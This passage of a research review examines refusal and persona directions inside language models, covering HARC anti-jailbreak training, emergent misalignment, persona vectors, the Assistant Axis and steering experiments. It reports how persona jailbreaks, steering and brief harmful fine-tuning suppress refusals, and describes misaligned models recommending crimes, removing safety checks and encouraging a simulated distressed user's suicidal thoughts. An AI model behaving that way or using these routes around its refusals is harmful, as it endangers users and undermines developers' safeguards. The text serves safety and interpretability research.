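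The researchers suggest that the first stage mainly installs a refusal gate and the second reorganises how the model writes harmful content. The order of events fits this account, but the second checkpoint had also had more training, and the researchers say a controlled experiment would be needed to identify the cause. The comparison measures writing harmful content and refusing, so it doesn't show whether either stage strengthened the link from judging harm to refusing.

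### Training harm and refusal together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to strengthen that link directly. They first recorded activations for successful jailbreaks in Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a persona left the harm signal high and the refusal signal low. Prompts that disguised the request as code lowered both. Once the model was writing its answer, the harm signal was strong for the persona prompts and moderate for the code prompts, yet the model continued. This looks like a failure of uptake, although a direction computed from harmful answers may partly detect the topic of the text the model has just written.

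Zhao and colleagues had also found that the harm signal survives fine-tuning that makes a model comply, so in principle a developer could make more use of it. The new method takes its harmfulness and refusal directions from the same two positions as theirs, then computes a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the reply. For each harmful prompt, training tries to reduce a penalty:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_refusal)

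Each p is the cosine similarity between the model's activation and the corresponding direction. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_refusal is 0.2, the penalty is 0 for harm plus 0.3 for refusal, so training pushes the refusal signal up. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies whenever either similarity is above zero. The training also includes examples of ordinary refusals for the model to imitate, and a term that keeps its replies to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

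The table gives the results before and after training. The attack score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how fully the replies complied, averaged over four types of jailbreak. XSTest and CoCoNot measure refusals of requests that the model should answer.

| Model | Attack score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
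| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

The smaller models became much harder to jailbreak without refusing more harmless requests overall, but the larger models refused more of them. Chua and colleagues describe the larger models' over-refusal as close to the original level, but users would notice a rise from 2.7 to 14.8 percent.

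If jailbreaks succeed because recognising harm doesn't lead the model to refuse, the method should help least where the model doesn't recognise the harm. The results roughly fit this prediction, as the smaller Llama's attack score fell only from 0.35 to 0.29 for requests disguised as code. The researchers accept that their method amplifies recognition the model already has but can't create it.

However, the penalty doesn't require the refusal signal to depend on the harm signal. It is the sum of two separate terms, so a model with a harm reading of 0.2 and a refusal reading of 0.6 gets the same penalty of 0.3 as in the example above. Training can lower the penalty by raising both signals in response to any feature of the harmful prompts, including alarming words. The two directions did become more similar in the layers the method trained, but this can happen without one signal causing the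 other.

Much of the improvement also came from the conventional part of the training, which consists of the imitated refusals and the term that protects harmless replies. On three of the jailbreak types, this part alone lowered Llama-3.1-8B's attack score from 0.492 to 0.233, and the full method lowered it to 0.120. The conventional part therefore accounts for about 70 percent of the gain in Llama, and about half in Qwen2.5-7B. The extra terms help, and they also reduced Llama's refusals on XSTest from 6.5 to 3.5 percent. But the results would look much the same if the method had mainly made both signals more reliable.

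A better test of the link would be to inject the same harm signal into the model before and after training. If training strengthened uptake, the signal should cause more refusals afterwards. Measuring warnings and verdicts as well would show whether the new link affects more than refusal. Whatever the training adds is easy to remove. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the protected Llama-3.1-8B on harmful examples, about 160 were enough to return it to its original level of compliance.

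## Whether persona directions carry judgment or only style

Fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo a model's refusals and also change how it behaves on subjects the examples never mention, as if it had become a different character. Researchers have found directions inside models, called persona directions, that control this change. These directions affect much more than refusal, so they are better candidates for a shared evaluation than the refusal direction. But a persona direction could change the model's style without changing its judgments.

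### Narrow training, broad effects

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that results from fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Beckmann and Butlin recount that Jan Betley found it by chance. He had fine-tuned a model to write insecure code for another experiment, and when he asked it about its alignment, it described itself as misaligned. His team then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, and it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

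Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They counted a reply as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to reverse the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

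Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so the model can't have learned from it what a malicious character thinks about money or politics. It must already have had most of that behaviour available.

The usual explanation is that pretraining gives a model a repertoire of personas, or stable characters it can adopt. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful assistant, so training that makes bad advice more likely strengthens such a character, which also has views on other things. Wang and colleagues found some direct support. When they artificially activated a feature for a toxic character in the original GPT-4o, the model became better at predicting the bad advice in every training set and worse at predicting almost all the good advice.

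### Four ways to find a persona direction

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, instructed Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to show a trait or to suppress it, and compared the activations during the replies. The comparison gave directions for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), and later for milder traits such as humour. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the directions predicted and controlled the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning caused. But the two sets of replies differed in their instructions and wording as well as in the trait, so a direction for evil could represent the instruction to be cruel or the style of cruel writing.

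Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split the middle layer of GPT-4o into 2.1 million features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most in models that fine-tuning had misaligned, and steered with each one. Ten controlled misalignment most strongly, the toxic persona feature most of all. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The rise in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. However, the team selected the features by a grader's score for misaligned replies, so a feature could qualify by changing the model's aims or by making it talk like a villain.

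In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a misaligned version of Qwen2.5-14B and subtracted its average activation on aligned replies from its average on misaligned ones. They report that adding this direction made the original model misaligned, and that removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned. The directions were very similar in models trained on bad medical advice and on extreme sports advice. Because both sets of replies came from one model, the direction can't simply represent the difference between two models, but it could still represent the different words in the two sets.

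Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, didn't look for a bad character at all. They asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and recorded up to 1,200 replies for each role. They then subtracted the average role from the model's default behaviour:

axis = mean(default assistant) − mean(other roles)

The axis was close to the main line along which the roles differed, which ran from evaluators and consultants at one end to ghosts and bards at the other. Anything that distinguishes a consultant from a ghost could contribute to the axis, including vocabulary. Steering far away from the assistant end made Llama and Gemma write mystical, poetic prose, so the axis evidently includes some style.

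Four tests can help separate style from judgment. A direction that affects the model's decisions should be active before the reply begins, because later activity might only reflect words already written. It should change different kinds of behaviour, such as giving advice and choosing an action, and not only the tone. If it carries moral judgment, it should change verdicts on what other people have done. Finally, if it affects how the model processes a request, not just how the model phrases the answer, it should work only when an experimenter sets it early.

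| Work | Active before the reply | Changes unlike behaviours | Changes third-party verdicts | Works only when set early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Partly: mainly one trait per direction | Not tested | Not tested separately |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, on some prompts | Yes | Not tested | Not tested: one layer only |
| Soligo and colleagues | No direct test | Yes, by a general misalignment score | Not tested | Evidence in favour |
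| Lu and colleagues | Indirect evidence | Yes | Not tested | Mixed evidence |

### Before the first word

Chen and colleagues measured the model's activation along a persona direction at the last token before the reply, and found that it predicted how strongly the reply would show the trait. Much of this predictive power came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the trait and prompts that discouraged it. If the trait is evil, a direction that only detects an instruction to be evil would predict the reply about as well as one that reflects a change in the model's own evaluation.

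The toxic persona feature raises a similar problem because it may respond to the presence of a morally questionable character whether or not the model is about to adopt that character. In ordinary text, it responds to quotations from such characters. Wang and colleagues also found that its highest activation on a prompt separated jailbreaks that describe a transgressive character from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96 (0.5 is guessing), so the feature was active before the model replied.

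Lu and colleagues measured each model's position on the axis from its replies, but they could predict that position fairly well from the user's latest message, which accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept models near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved them away. The information that determines the persona is therefore largely available before the reply, although this doesn't show that the axis itself is active by then.

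Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B gradually comes to describe itself as conscious. They held the model near the assistant end of the axis whenever it was writing, but its readings on the user's words hardly changed. This suggests that during the user's turn the axis describes the user and not the model's current persona, so a reading from that turn can't show which persona the model will adopt.

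To find out how the persona persists between replies, Beckmann and Butlin altered the stored attention data from the model's earlier replies, moving it towards the assistant end without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a ghost in the machine, while the altered model always called itself a language model. On 12 further questions about experience, AI morality and safety, the alteration lowered the model's average score for the conscious-seeming persona from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. This is good evidence that a persona can be in place before a new reply begins, but it comes from one model and one conversation.

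### More than a tone of voice

Persona directions in GPT-4o carry more than style, because steering with them changed the substance of the model's answers. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often, but it didn't increase factual errors in ordinary answers. Strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. In other tests, the toxic persona feature made the model more willing to remove safety checks to complete a task, but no more likely to lie about using tools it lacked. This selectivity is hard to explain as general damage to the model or as a single tendency to do whatever is bad.

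Steering along the Assistant Axis also changes the substance of a model's answers. Lu and colleagues told Llama to play an eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses. Without steering, the model suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. When they steered it towards the assistant end, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. In most cases the steered models still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. If the axis were a gate for refusals, we would expect them to decline instead.

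The team also tried a gentler intervention called activation capping, which changes an activation only if its reading falls below a floor:

h′ = h + (τ − h · v)v, when h · v is below τ

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the floor. In the toy example, v would be (0.6, 0.8), and the prompt at (2, 1) has a reading of 2.0. With a floor of 5, capping adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8), which moves the prompt to (3.8, 3.4) and raises its reading to 5. A prompt with a reading of 7 would not move.

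Jailbreaks that assign a persona produced harmful replies in 65 to 89 percent of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 4.5 percent without a jailbreak. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut the harmful replies by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In one conversation without a jailbreak, Llama drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts in a simulated user in distress. Capping prevented this.

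The axis affects harmful behaviour but doesn't seem to measure harm. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, then a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant end, yet the demon gave more harmful replies. Moving away from the assistant end seems to let the model adopt other characters, and its values then depend on which one it adopts.

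Role-play can also be largely a matter of style, and an experimenter who looked only at style might not notice when it goes deeper. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish shallow roles from personas, and cite a study in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model pushed more deeply into the character did not. In another study they describe, models gave convincing impressions of historical figures while their internal representation of what is true stayed largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changed that representation more broadly.

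### Verdicts on other people

None of the four persona-direction papers reports a test of whether steering changes how the model morally judges a third party. This is the most important gap, because a villainous character could recommend theft and still say, if asked, that someone who stole did wrong.

One of the questions that Lu and colleagues used to build their role vectors could be used in such a test: "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" They scored whether the model stayed in its role, not how harshly it judged those people. They could ask the question again with no role assigned while steering the model along the axis, then score the verdict separately from the tone.

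Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, come closer to measuring moral judgment, though they don't use steering. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and a control version of each on secure code. Each version answered 30 questions from a standard moral questionnaire while playing each of 100 ordinary characters, such as a Himalayan tour guide. It rated statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" from 0 to 5, ten times per character.

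The misaligned models gave more extreme answers. The share of 0s and 5s from GPT-4o was 19 percent before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code, and 73 percent after training on insecure code. A change in tone alone shouldn't affect a numerical rating, so emergent misalignment seems to change judgments as well as style.

The misaligned models' answers also became less stable. Costa and Vicente define robustness as 1 divided by the average spread of a character's repeated answers to one question. Robustness fell by an average of 75 percent in these models, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in the spread. It also fell by 60 percent in the controls, where the spread grew about two and a half times, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning in general. The two groups differed more clearly in how far repeated answers varied. When answers varied in the controls, they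 usually covered two neighbouring ratings, while in most of the misaligned models they more often differed by two points or more.

General loss of ability doesn't explain these results. None of the four models had a detectable loss on a test of general knowledge. All three versions of GPT-4o also answered perfectly when asked only to look up a number in a table and return it in the same format.

The misaligned models also don't seem to have simply adopted an evil character. When Costa and Vicente told the original models to play toxic characters, the models rated care and fairness lower. Most of the misaligned models, answering without a role, gave high ratings to nearly everything, including care and fairness. This fits poorly with the view that one persona explains emergent misalignment. But a model can easily agree that compassion matters, and a questionnaire may not show how it would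 judge a particular person's act.

### Gateway features and late steering

Beckmann and Butlin propose that persona directions are *gateway features*. They suggest that a model's weights contain many routes from a question to an answer, some of which contradict each other, and that a persona direction determines which routes are open. One model trained to delete files chose Hitler when asked about dinner guests. Its training can't have taught it whom to invite to dinner, so the route to that answer must have existed already, and the training made it available.

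A gateway feature comes before the model's assessments and affects many types of reply, so it is not an output gate, despite its name. The hypothesis therefore predicts that steering in late layers will fail, because the model's route is already set by then. Beckmann and Butlin cite Soligo and colleagues, among others, for evidence that steering along persona directions works best in a narrow band of central layers and has essentially no effect in late ones.

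Late steering could fail for other reasons. The model may represent the persona along a different direction in later layers. The residual stream also tends to grow as layers add to it, so a push of fixed size has less effect later. A fair comparison would find the persona direction separately at each layer and scale the push to the typical size of that layer's activations.

Even a fair result wouldn't identify a gateway feature, because steering a judgment of harm should also work best before the model has used that judgment. In Sarvam-30B, for example, steering along the harm direction became less effective after the middle layers. Failure at late layers is evidence against a direction that only adjusts the wording of the output, but it doesn't distinguish an evaluation from a feature that selects among evaluations.

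The Assistant Axis fits the prediction less well. Lu and colleagues computed a separate axis for each layer and tried capping at many depths. Capping worked best at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama, roughly 70 to 90 percent of the way through. If the model's route had been set by the middle layers, capping that late should not have changed it.

Two explanations could reconcile these results. Lu and colleagues looked for the best balance between safety and ability, so capping earlier layers might have changed behaviour more but also reduced ability more. Capping also applies to every token, so a change in a late layer can influence the next word, which the model then processes from the first layer onwards. Part of the effect may therefore come from the text the model has already written. An experimenter could check this by removing the cap after the first few words.

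### What else fine-tuning changes

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search for persona features in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They fine-tuned each model on harmful advice and on good advice about the same subjects, then compared the two versions, so effects of the subject should cancel out.

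The 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most mainly concerned the structure of the conversation, the layout of the prompt or particular words, rather than character or morality. Features of prompt structure dominated the early layers, and features of output structure the later ones. Among the rest, features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

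A difference in means between misaligned and aligned activations averages over everything that changed, so it could contain a good deal of formatting along with the persona. How much a feature changed didn't predict its effect in steering. Vetter and colleagues therefore chose about 30 promising features per model by their meaning, and about 20 percent of these made an aligned model misaligned when used for steering. Random features from the same lists almost never did.

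One of the features that worked, in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned replies 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after harmful fine-tuning. Three others, in Gemma 2 9B, produced different kinds of answer to the same question, from dreams of being worshipped to strict rules for men and women. So there are probably several misaligned personas, or several parts of one, and a single direction for "evil" may be an average of them.

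All the successful features came from the middle layers, as the gateway hypothesis predicts. But the team also steered mainly at those layers, and no layer they analysed was more than about two-thirds of the way through its network, so the result can't show that steering at later layers fails.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the successful features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same content clearly changed behaviour. This may be because the examples need to show the assistant itself giving the malicious answer, or because the phrasing of model-written text matters. The form of the training text therefore seems to affect how a model acquires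 a bad persona, even if the persona then affects more than the form of the model's output.

Costa and Vicente found another change that a single switch doesn't easily explain. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 character descriptions and used the participation ratio, which Reblitz-Richardson applied to OLMo-3, to measure how many independent directions the activations used. In the last layer, the ratio was 10.5 percent lower in the misaligned model than in the original, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than in the control. The misaligned model's representations of different characters were therefore slightly less varied.

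Adding one fixed vector to every activation would leave this ratio unchanged, because it moves all the characters together. Adding a vector along a persona direction in the last layer therefore can't have caused the fall. Adding one in an earlier layer could have, since later layers might respond to it differently for different characters. The fall was also small, averaging about half a percentage point across the 94 layers relative to the control. The result suggests that persona directions are only part of what harmful fine-tuning changes.

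### A setting that changes how judgments are used

A persona direction might be a setting that changes how the model makes its judgments or what it does with them, rather than an evaluation or an output gate itself. For example, it might determine whether recognising harm makes a model avoid a task or prefer it, much as a car's gear lever determines whether pressing the accelerator moves the car forwards or backwards.

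In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Gemma-3-27B to choose which of two tasks to complete, and used its choices to give each task a preference score. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from the model's activations, and called the probe's direction a preference vector. This vector helped determine the model's choices. When they added it to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other, the model chose the first task about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent when they reversed the signs.

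The team next compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, reading the probe after a reply that carried out each task. In the default assistant, harmful tasks scored an average of 4.52 points lower. When a prompt told the model to adopt an evil persona, they scored 1.15 points higher. We can write this as a simple formula:

preference = baseline + s × harm

If harm is 1 for a harmful task and 0 for a harmless one, s is −4.52 in the assistant and +1.15 in the evil persona. The same information about harm could feed the same preference vector in both cases, with the persona changing the strength and sign of the link:

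```
                persona
                   │ sets s
                   ▼
harm judgment ─────●─────► preference ─────► choice of task
```

The wording of the evil prompt might have caused the change. To check, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a separate model that only represents the content of text. The second probe's difference between harmful and harmless tasks shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but didn't change sign, so the wording may explain some of the shift, but probably not the reversal. A different persona prompt didn't cause a reversal, so a persona alone isn't enough to produce one.

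The vector found in the assistant also steered choices under six other personas. On open-ended prompts, adding it seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian, while the default assistant became no more evil. This looks like a shared evaluation that ranks options by how much the current persona favours them, not by a fixed standard of harm. The sharing isn't complete, since a probe trained on one persona works best on that persona.

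Steering along the preference vector worked mainly between layers 17 and 26 of 62, which also fits the idea of an evaluation that acts before the output. The probe generalised best later, at layer 32, so information about preference was still easy to read after the layers where changing it had the most effect.

Gilg and colleagues measured preferences, not judgments of harm. An evil character has to recognise harm to prefer it, so its judgment might be the same as the assistant's. Chua and colleagues' recordings for HARC fit this account, because when jailbreaks gave Llama a persona, its harm signal stayed high but its refusal signal was low. In that case, the persona would change how the model acts on its judgment without changing the judgment. Costa and Vicente's questionnaire results suggest that harmful fine-tuning can also change how a model makes judgments. A persona setting might change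 the judgment, how the model acts on it, or both.

A shared persona setting would explain why many behaviours change together, but it would unify them differently from a shared harm judgment. If the model's refusals, warnings and verdicts all relied on one judgment, an error about a poison should affect all three. If they shared only the setting and relied on separate judgments, the model could make that error in its warnings alone, though a change of persona could still affect every behaviour at once without any error about the poison.

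If an assistant avoids harm only while it is in its usual persona, we can't use its good behaviour on thousands of new requests to predict what it will do after a long emotional conversation has moved it out of that persona. On the pattern view of attitudes, such a model would be only partly averse to harm, because the exceptions follow from its character and aren't excusable failures.

Experimenters could test what a persona direction carries by steering along it and measuring the model's preferences for matched harmful and harmless tasks. Suppose the harmless task scores 8 and the harmful one 3 before steering. If the direction carried a general judgment that everything is more dangerous, steering might lower both scores by 2, to 6 and 1, leaving the gap at 5. If it changed how the model evaluates each kind of task, steering might move the scores to 4 and 5, so that the model preferred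 the harmful task. If it carried only style, the scores should stay at 8 and 3, even if the model explained its choice in a pirate's voice. Gilg and colleagues saw preferences reverse when they changed the persona with a prompt. The next step would be to test whether steering also reverses them when the prompt stays the same, and to ask the model to judge somebody else who had carried out the harmful task.

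## Experiments that combine persona and refusal

A persona could make a model refuse less by changing its judgment of harm or by blocking the refusal after the model has judged a request harmful. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Viola Zhong and Qirui Li tried to locate the effect by steering two chat models along a persona direction and the refusal direction in the same run. They concluded that the persona acts late, on a refusal the model has already computed. Their results show that a persona direction can suppress refusal, but provide much weaker evidence about where it does so.

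### A compliant persona in Llama and Qwen

Zhong and Li built a "compliant" persona direction for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They compared activations under instructions to answer every question in full with activations under instructions to withhold information, reading both just before the reply. They then added the direction at layer 20 (of 32 in Llama and 28 in Qwen) and gave each model 313 harmful requests. Refusals fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen.

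Only 42.2 percent of Llama's replies counted as harmful, meaning that they contained no stock refusal phrase and at least one of two automated judges rated them harmful. Another 56.2 percent were classed as "degenerate", which Zhong and Li describe as typically incoherent or off-topic. But this class includes every reply that is neither a stock refusal nor harmful, so it would also include coherent warnings and harmless partial answers. Unsteered Qwen's replies were classed as "degenerate" 25.9 percent of the time, and an ordinary chat model is unlikely to write nonsense that often.

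The steered models also answered 50 harmless test questions coherently, though easy questions don't always reveal this kind of damage. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering at the Source* that strong persona steering could make the same two models' text incoherent while barely changing their scores on a general-knowledge test. Some of Llama's "degenerate" replies may therefore have been incoherent, but we can't tell how many from the figures.

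The table gives the refusal rates for the main combinations. In every row after the first, the persona direction is added at layer 20.

| Further intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering at all | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Add refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Add refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
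| Remove persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

### Persona or anti-refusal

At layer 20, the persona and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Exactly opposite directions would score −1, so Zhong and Li argue that the persona can't work by directly cancelling the refusal signal. But a large enough push along the persona direction can cancel the signal even when the cosine is small. At −0.18, a push of 15 units lowers the reading on the refusal direction by 2.7 units, which would remove most of a 3-unit signal. Zhong and Li don't report refusal readings during steering, so cancellation remains possible.

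Part of the effect may also come from how the persona direction was built. One instruction on the withholding side was to "always deflect, redirect, or refuse". The direction therefore partly represents the difference between answering and refusing, so adding it would very likely affect refusals.

The small cosines don't rule this out, because the refusal direction came from contrasting harmful with harmless prompts and so contains harm as well as refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a cleaner contrast, between harmful requests that a model refused and those it answered. An experimenter could remove the part of the persona direction that lies along the refusal direction from this contrast, then steer with what remains. If refusals still fell, direct cancellation at that layer could not be the reason.

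### Adding the refusal signal back

Some evidence for a late gate comes from adding the refusal direction at different layers. At layer 14, this didn't restore refusals, but at layers 22 and 24 it partly restored them in Llama and fully restored them in Qwen. Zhong and Li infer that the persona suppresses the refusal signal somewhere between these layers, after the model has computed it.

Besides failing, the early addition changed Llama's replies, and the judges disagreed about the result. One judge labelled 98.1 percent of the replies unsafe, but another, which rated how much harmful detail they contained from 0 to 3, gave an average of only 0.01, down from 0.61 with the persona alone.

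Another combined experiment suggests that adding the refusal direction early itself interferes with refusing. When Zhong and Li removed the persona direction at layer 22, Llama refused 85.9 percent of the requests. When they also added the refusal direction at layer 14, it refused only 31.9 percent. If the persona had been the only obstacle, the extra refusal signal should not have made refusals rarer. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate failure, and they base their main claim on removing the persona instead.

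The late additions also provide little evidence about location, because a push towards refusal near the output could produce an apology whether the persona had blocked an existing refusal or made the model judge the request harmless.

### Removing a direction where it was added

Zhong and Li's most striking result is that removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusals almost completely. But they had also added the direction at layer 20, and according to their appendix, they removed it immediately, before it could affect any other layer.

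In the toy example from the first section, steering moved the activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5) along the direction (3, 4). Removing that direction from either point leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the size of the push makes no difference. The result at layer 20 is therefore the same as removing the persona direction from a model that nobody had steered towards compliance.

Removal at layer 18 is just as uninformative. The persona vector is not added until layer 20, so removal at layer 18 could hardly have restored refusals, wherever personas normally act. Adding the vector at layer 20 is enough to produce the contrast between layers 18 and 20, so the contrast does not by itself support a narrow band of late layers.

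The random control doesn't help locate the effect. A random direction has almost nothing in common with the persona direction, so removing it leaves the push in place. The control does show that disturbing layer 22 isn't enough to bring refusals back. A more useful control would add a random vector of the same length at layer 20, to check whether any large push stops the models from refusing.

Only the removals at layers 22 and 24 show what happened downstream. The persona had lowered Llama's refusal rate by 95.8 percentage points. Removing it at layer 22 recovered 84.3 points (88 percent of the loss), while removing it at layer 24 recovered only 50 percent. In Qwen, removing it at layer 22 recovered slightly more than the whole loss, and removing it at layer 24 recovered 17 percent.

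The first two layers after the addition therefore caused little lasting loss of refusal. Much of the effect came from the next two layers, and in Llama about half came from layers after those. This is good evidence that a persona vector added at layer 20 can suppress refusal through late layers. It doesn't show that a persona normally acts there, because an addition at layer 20 can't affect anything the model computed before that layer on the same token.

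That restriction matters most in Llama. Izawa and colleagues studied six other personas, including evil, humorous and sycophantic ones, and found that the directions for them formed at attention layer 14 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. A persona that arises from a prompt would therefore have about six layers to influence Llama before Zhong and Li's intervention begins. Reblitz-Richardson's patches also suggest that Llama has computed its refusal decision before layer 16. If a persona normally changes the judgment behind that decision, Zhong and Li's experiment could not have detected that change.

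Removing both the added push and the models' natural component along the compliance direction at layer 20 left refusals within two percentage points of their usual rates. Ordinary refusals therefore hardly depend on that direction at layer 20, even though a strong persona vector can suppress refusal. Zhong and Li's broader conclusion, that refusal depends on late persona representations, goes beyond this evidence. In the conference abstract of *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, they claim more cautiously that "personas can condition refusal".

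### Other experiments on the pair

Reblitz-Richardson removed a persona direction and the refusal direction in separate runs of OLMo-3. Removing the persona direction changed only one of 100 refusal decisions, and accuracy on moral questions fell from 0.742 to 0.725. However, this direction represents the assistant's tone, not its willingness to comply. Removing the refusal direction made the model comply with every borderline request, and the differences in compliance between four persona instructions almost disappeared. Personas might act through refusal, but the differences would also disappear if the model complied regardless of persona.

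Persona directions unrelated to compliance can also affect refusal. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added persona directions during fine-tuning and removed them afterwards, a method meant to stop a model from learning a bad trait. With the direction for making things up at full strength, 22.0 percent of attacks succeeded against Llama and 4.4 percent against Qwen, compared with 61.0 and 72.3 percent without it. The models still made things up in at least 70 percent of cases.

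The sycophancy direction, which sounds closer to compliance, had only small effects, and their sign varied between safety tests. Fine-tuning on invented facts seems to have damaged refusal by itself, so preventing that damage may account for much of the improvement. Tang and colleagues didn't intervene on the refusal direction, so their results don't show how the persona affects it.

Role-play prompts provide a more natural test, since the persona can act at any layer. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) measured how much of a model's usual internal difference between harmful and harmless requests remained when a role-play prompt surrounded them. A score of 1 means the difference kept its full strength along its usual direction. In three models, when role-play prevented a refusal, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 where the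 answer begins. When the models still refused, the score where the answer begins was 0.26 to 0.30.

This pattern is consistent with a persona that leaves the harm judgment intact but weakens its effect on the answer. But a model reads from left to right, so its activations at the request can't reflect role-play instructions that come later, and some of the preserved signal may predate part of the role-play. The persona was also only one component of the prompts, and the others accounted for much of the effect. When Chowdhury and colleagues shifted the activations at the start of the answer to reverse the effect of one such component, refusals rose, but in Gemma refusals of harmless requests also rose, by 87.4 percentage points. Because the change was so indiscriminate, it looks more like closing an output gate than restoring a judgment.

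### Early switch or late gate

Zhong and Li's result conflicts with the strongest version of Beckmann and Butlin's gateway hypothesis, which says that personas act early and that steering late should have almost no effect. Steering worked at layer 20, which is 62 percent of the way through Llama and 71 percent of the way through Qwen. The effect came mainly through later layers.

Both accounts could be true of different behaviours. A persona might determine early in the network which values and opinions the model draws on, and separately make an apology less likely near the output. A result from Gilg and colleagues suggests an evaluative route as well. Steering along their preference vector, whose readings change with the persona, overrode refusals and also made the model less likely to flag ethical problems in long texts. A change confined to an output gate for refusals would not explain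 the second effect. The steering also worked best in the first half of the network, well before where Zhong and Li intervened.

### An experiment that would decide

To locate the persona's effect, an experimenter should add the persona at several depths and remove it at several later ones. *Many Are My Names* (2026) offers a precedent for the first half, with persona-related features injected at layers 9, 17 and 22 and their effects measured further on. For most of the features injected at layer 9, the effect peaked around layer 20, so an early persona signal may need many layers to develop. In Llama, the two accounts would make different predictions:

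| Persona direction | If it is an early switch | If it acts on a late gate |
|---|---|---|
| Added at layer 8, removed at layer 16 | Refusals stay low | Refusals return |
| Added at layer 8 and left in place | Refusals fall | Refusals fall |
| Added at layer 22 | Little change | Refusals fall |

The first row is the most informative, because the persona is gone before the late layers run. The experimenter would fit the direction and size of the push separately for each layer, and add random vectors of the same length as a control. The measurement should cover only the first few words of the reply, before the model's own text can carry a late change back to the early layers.

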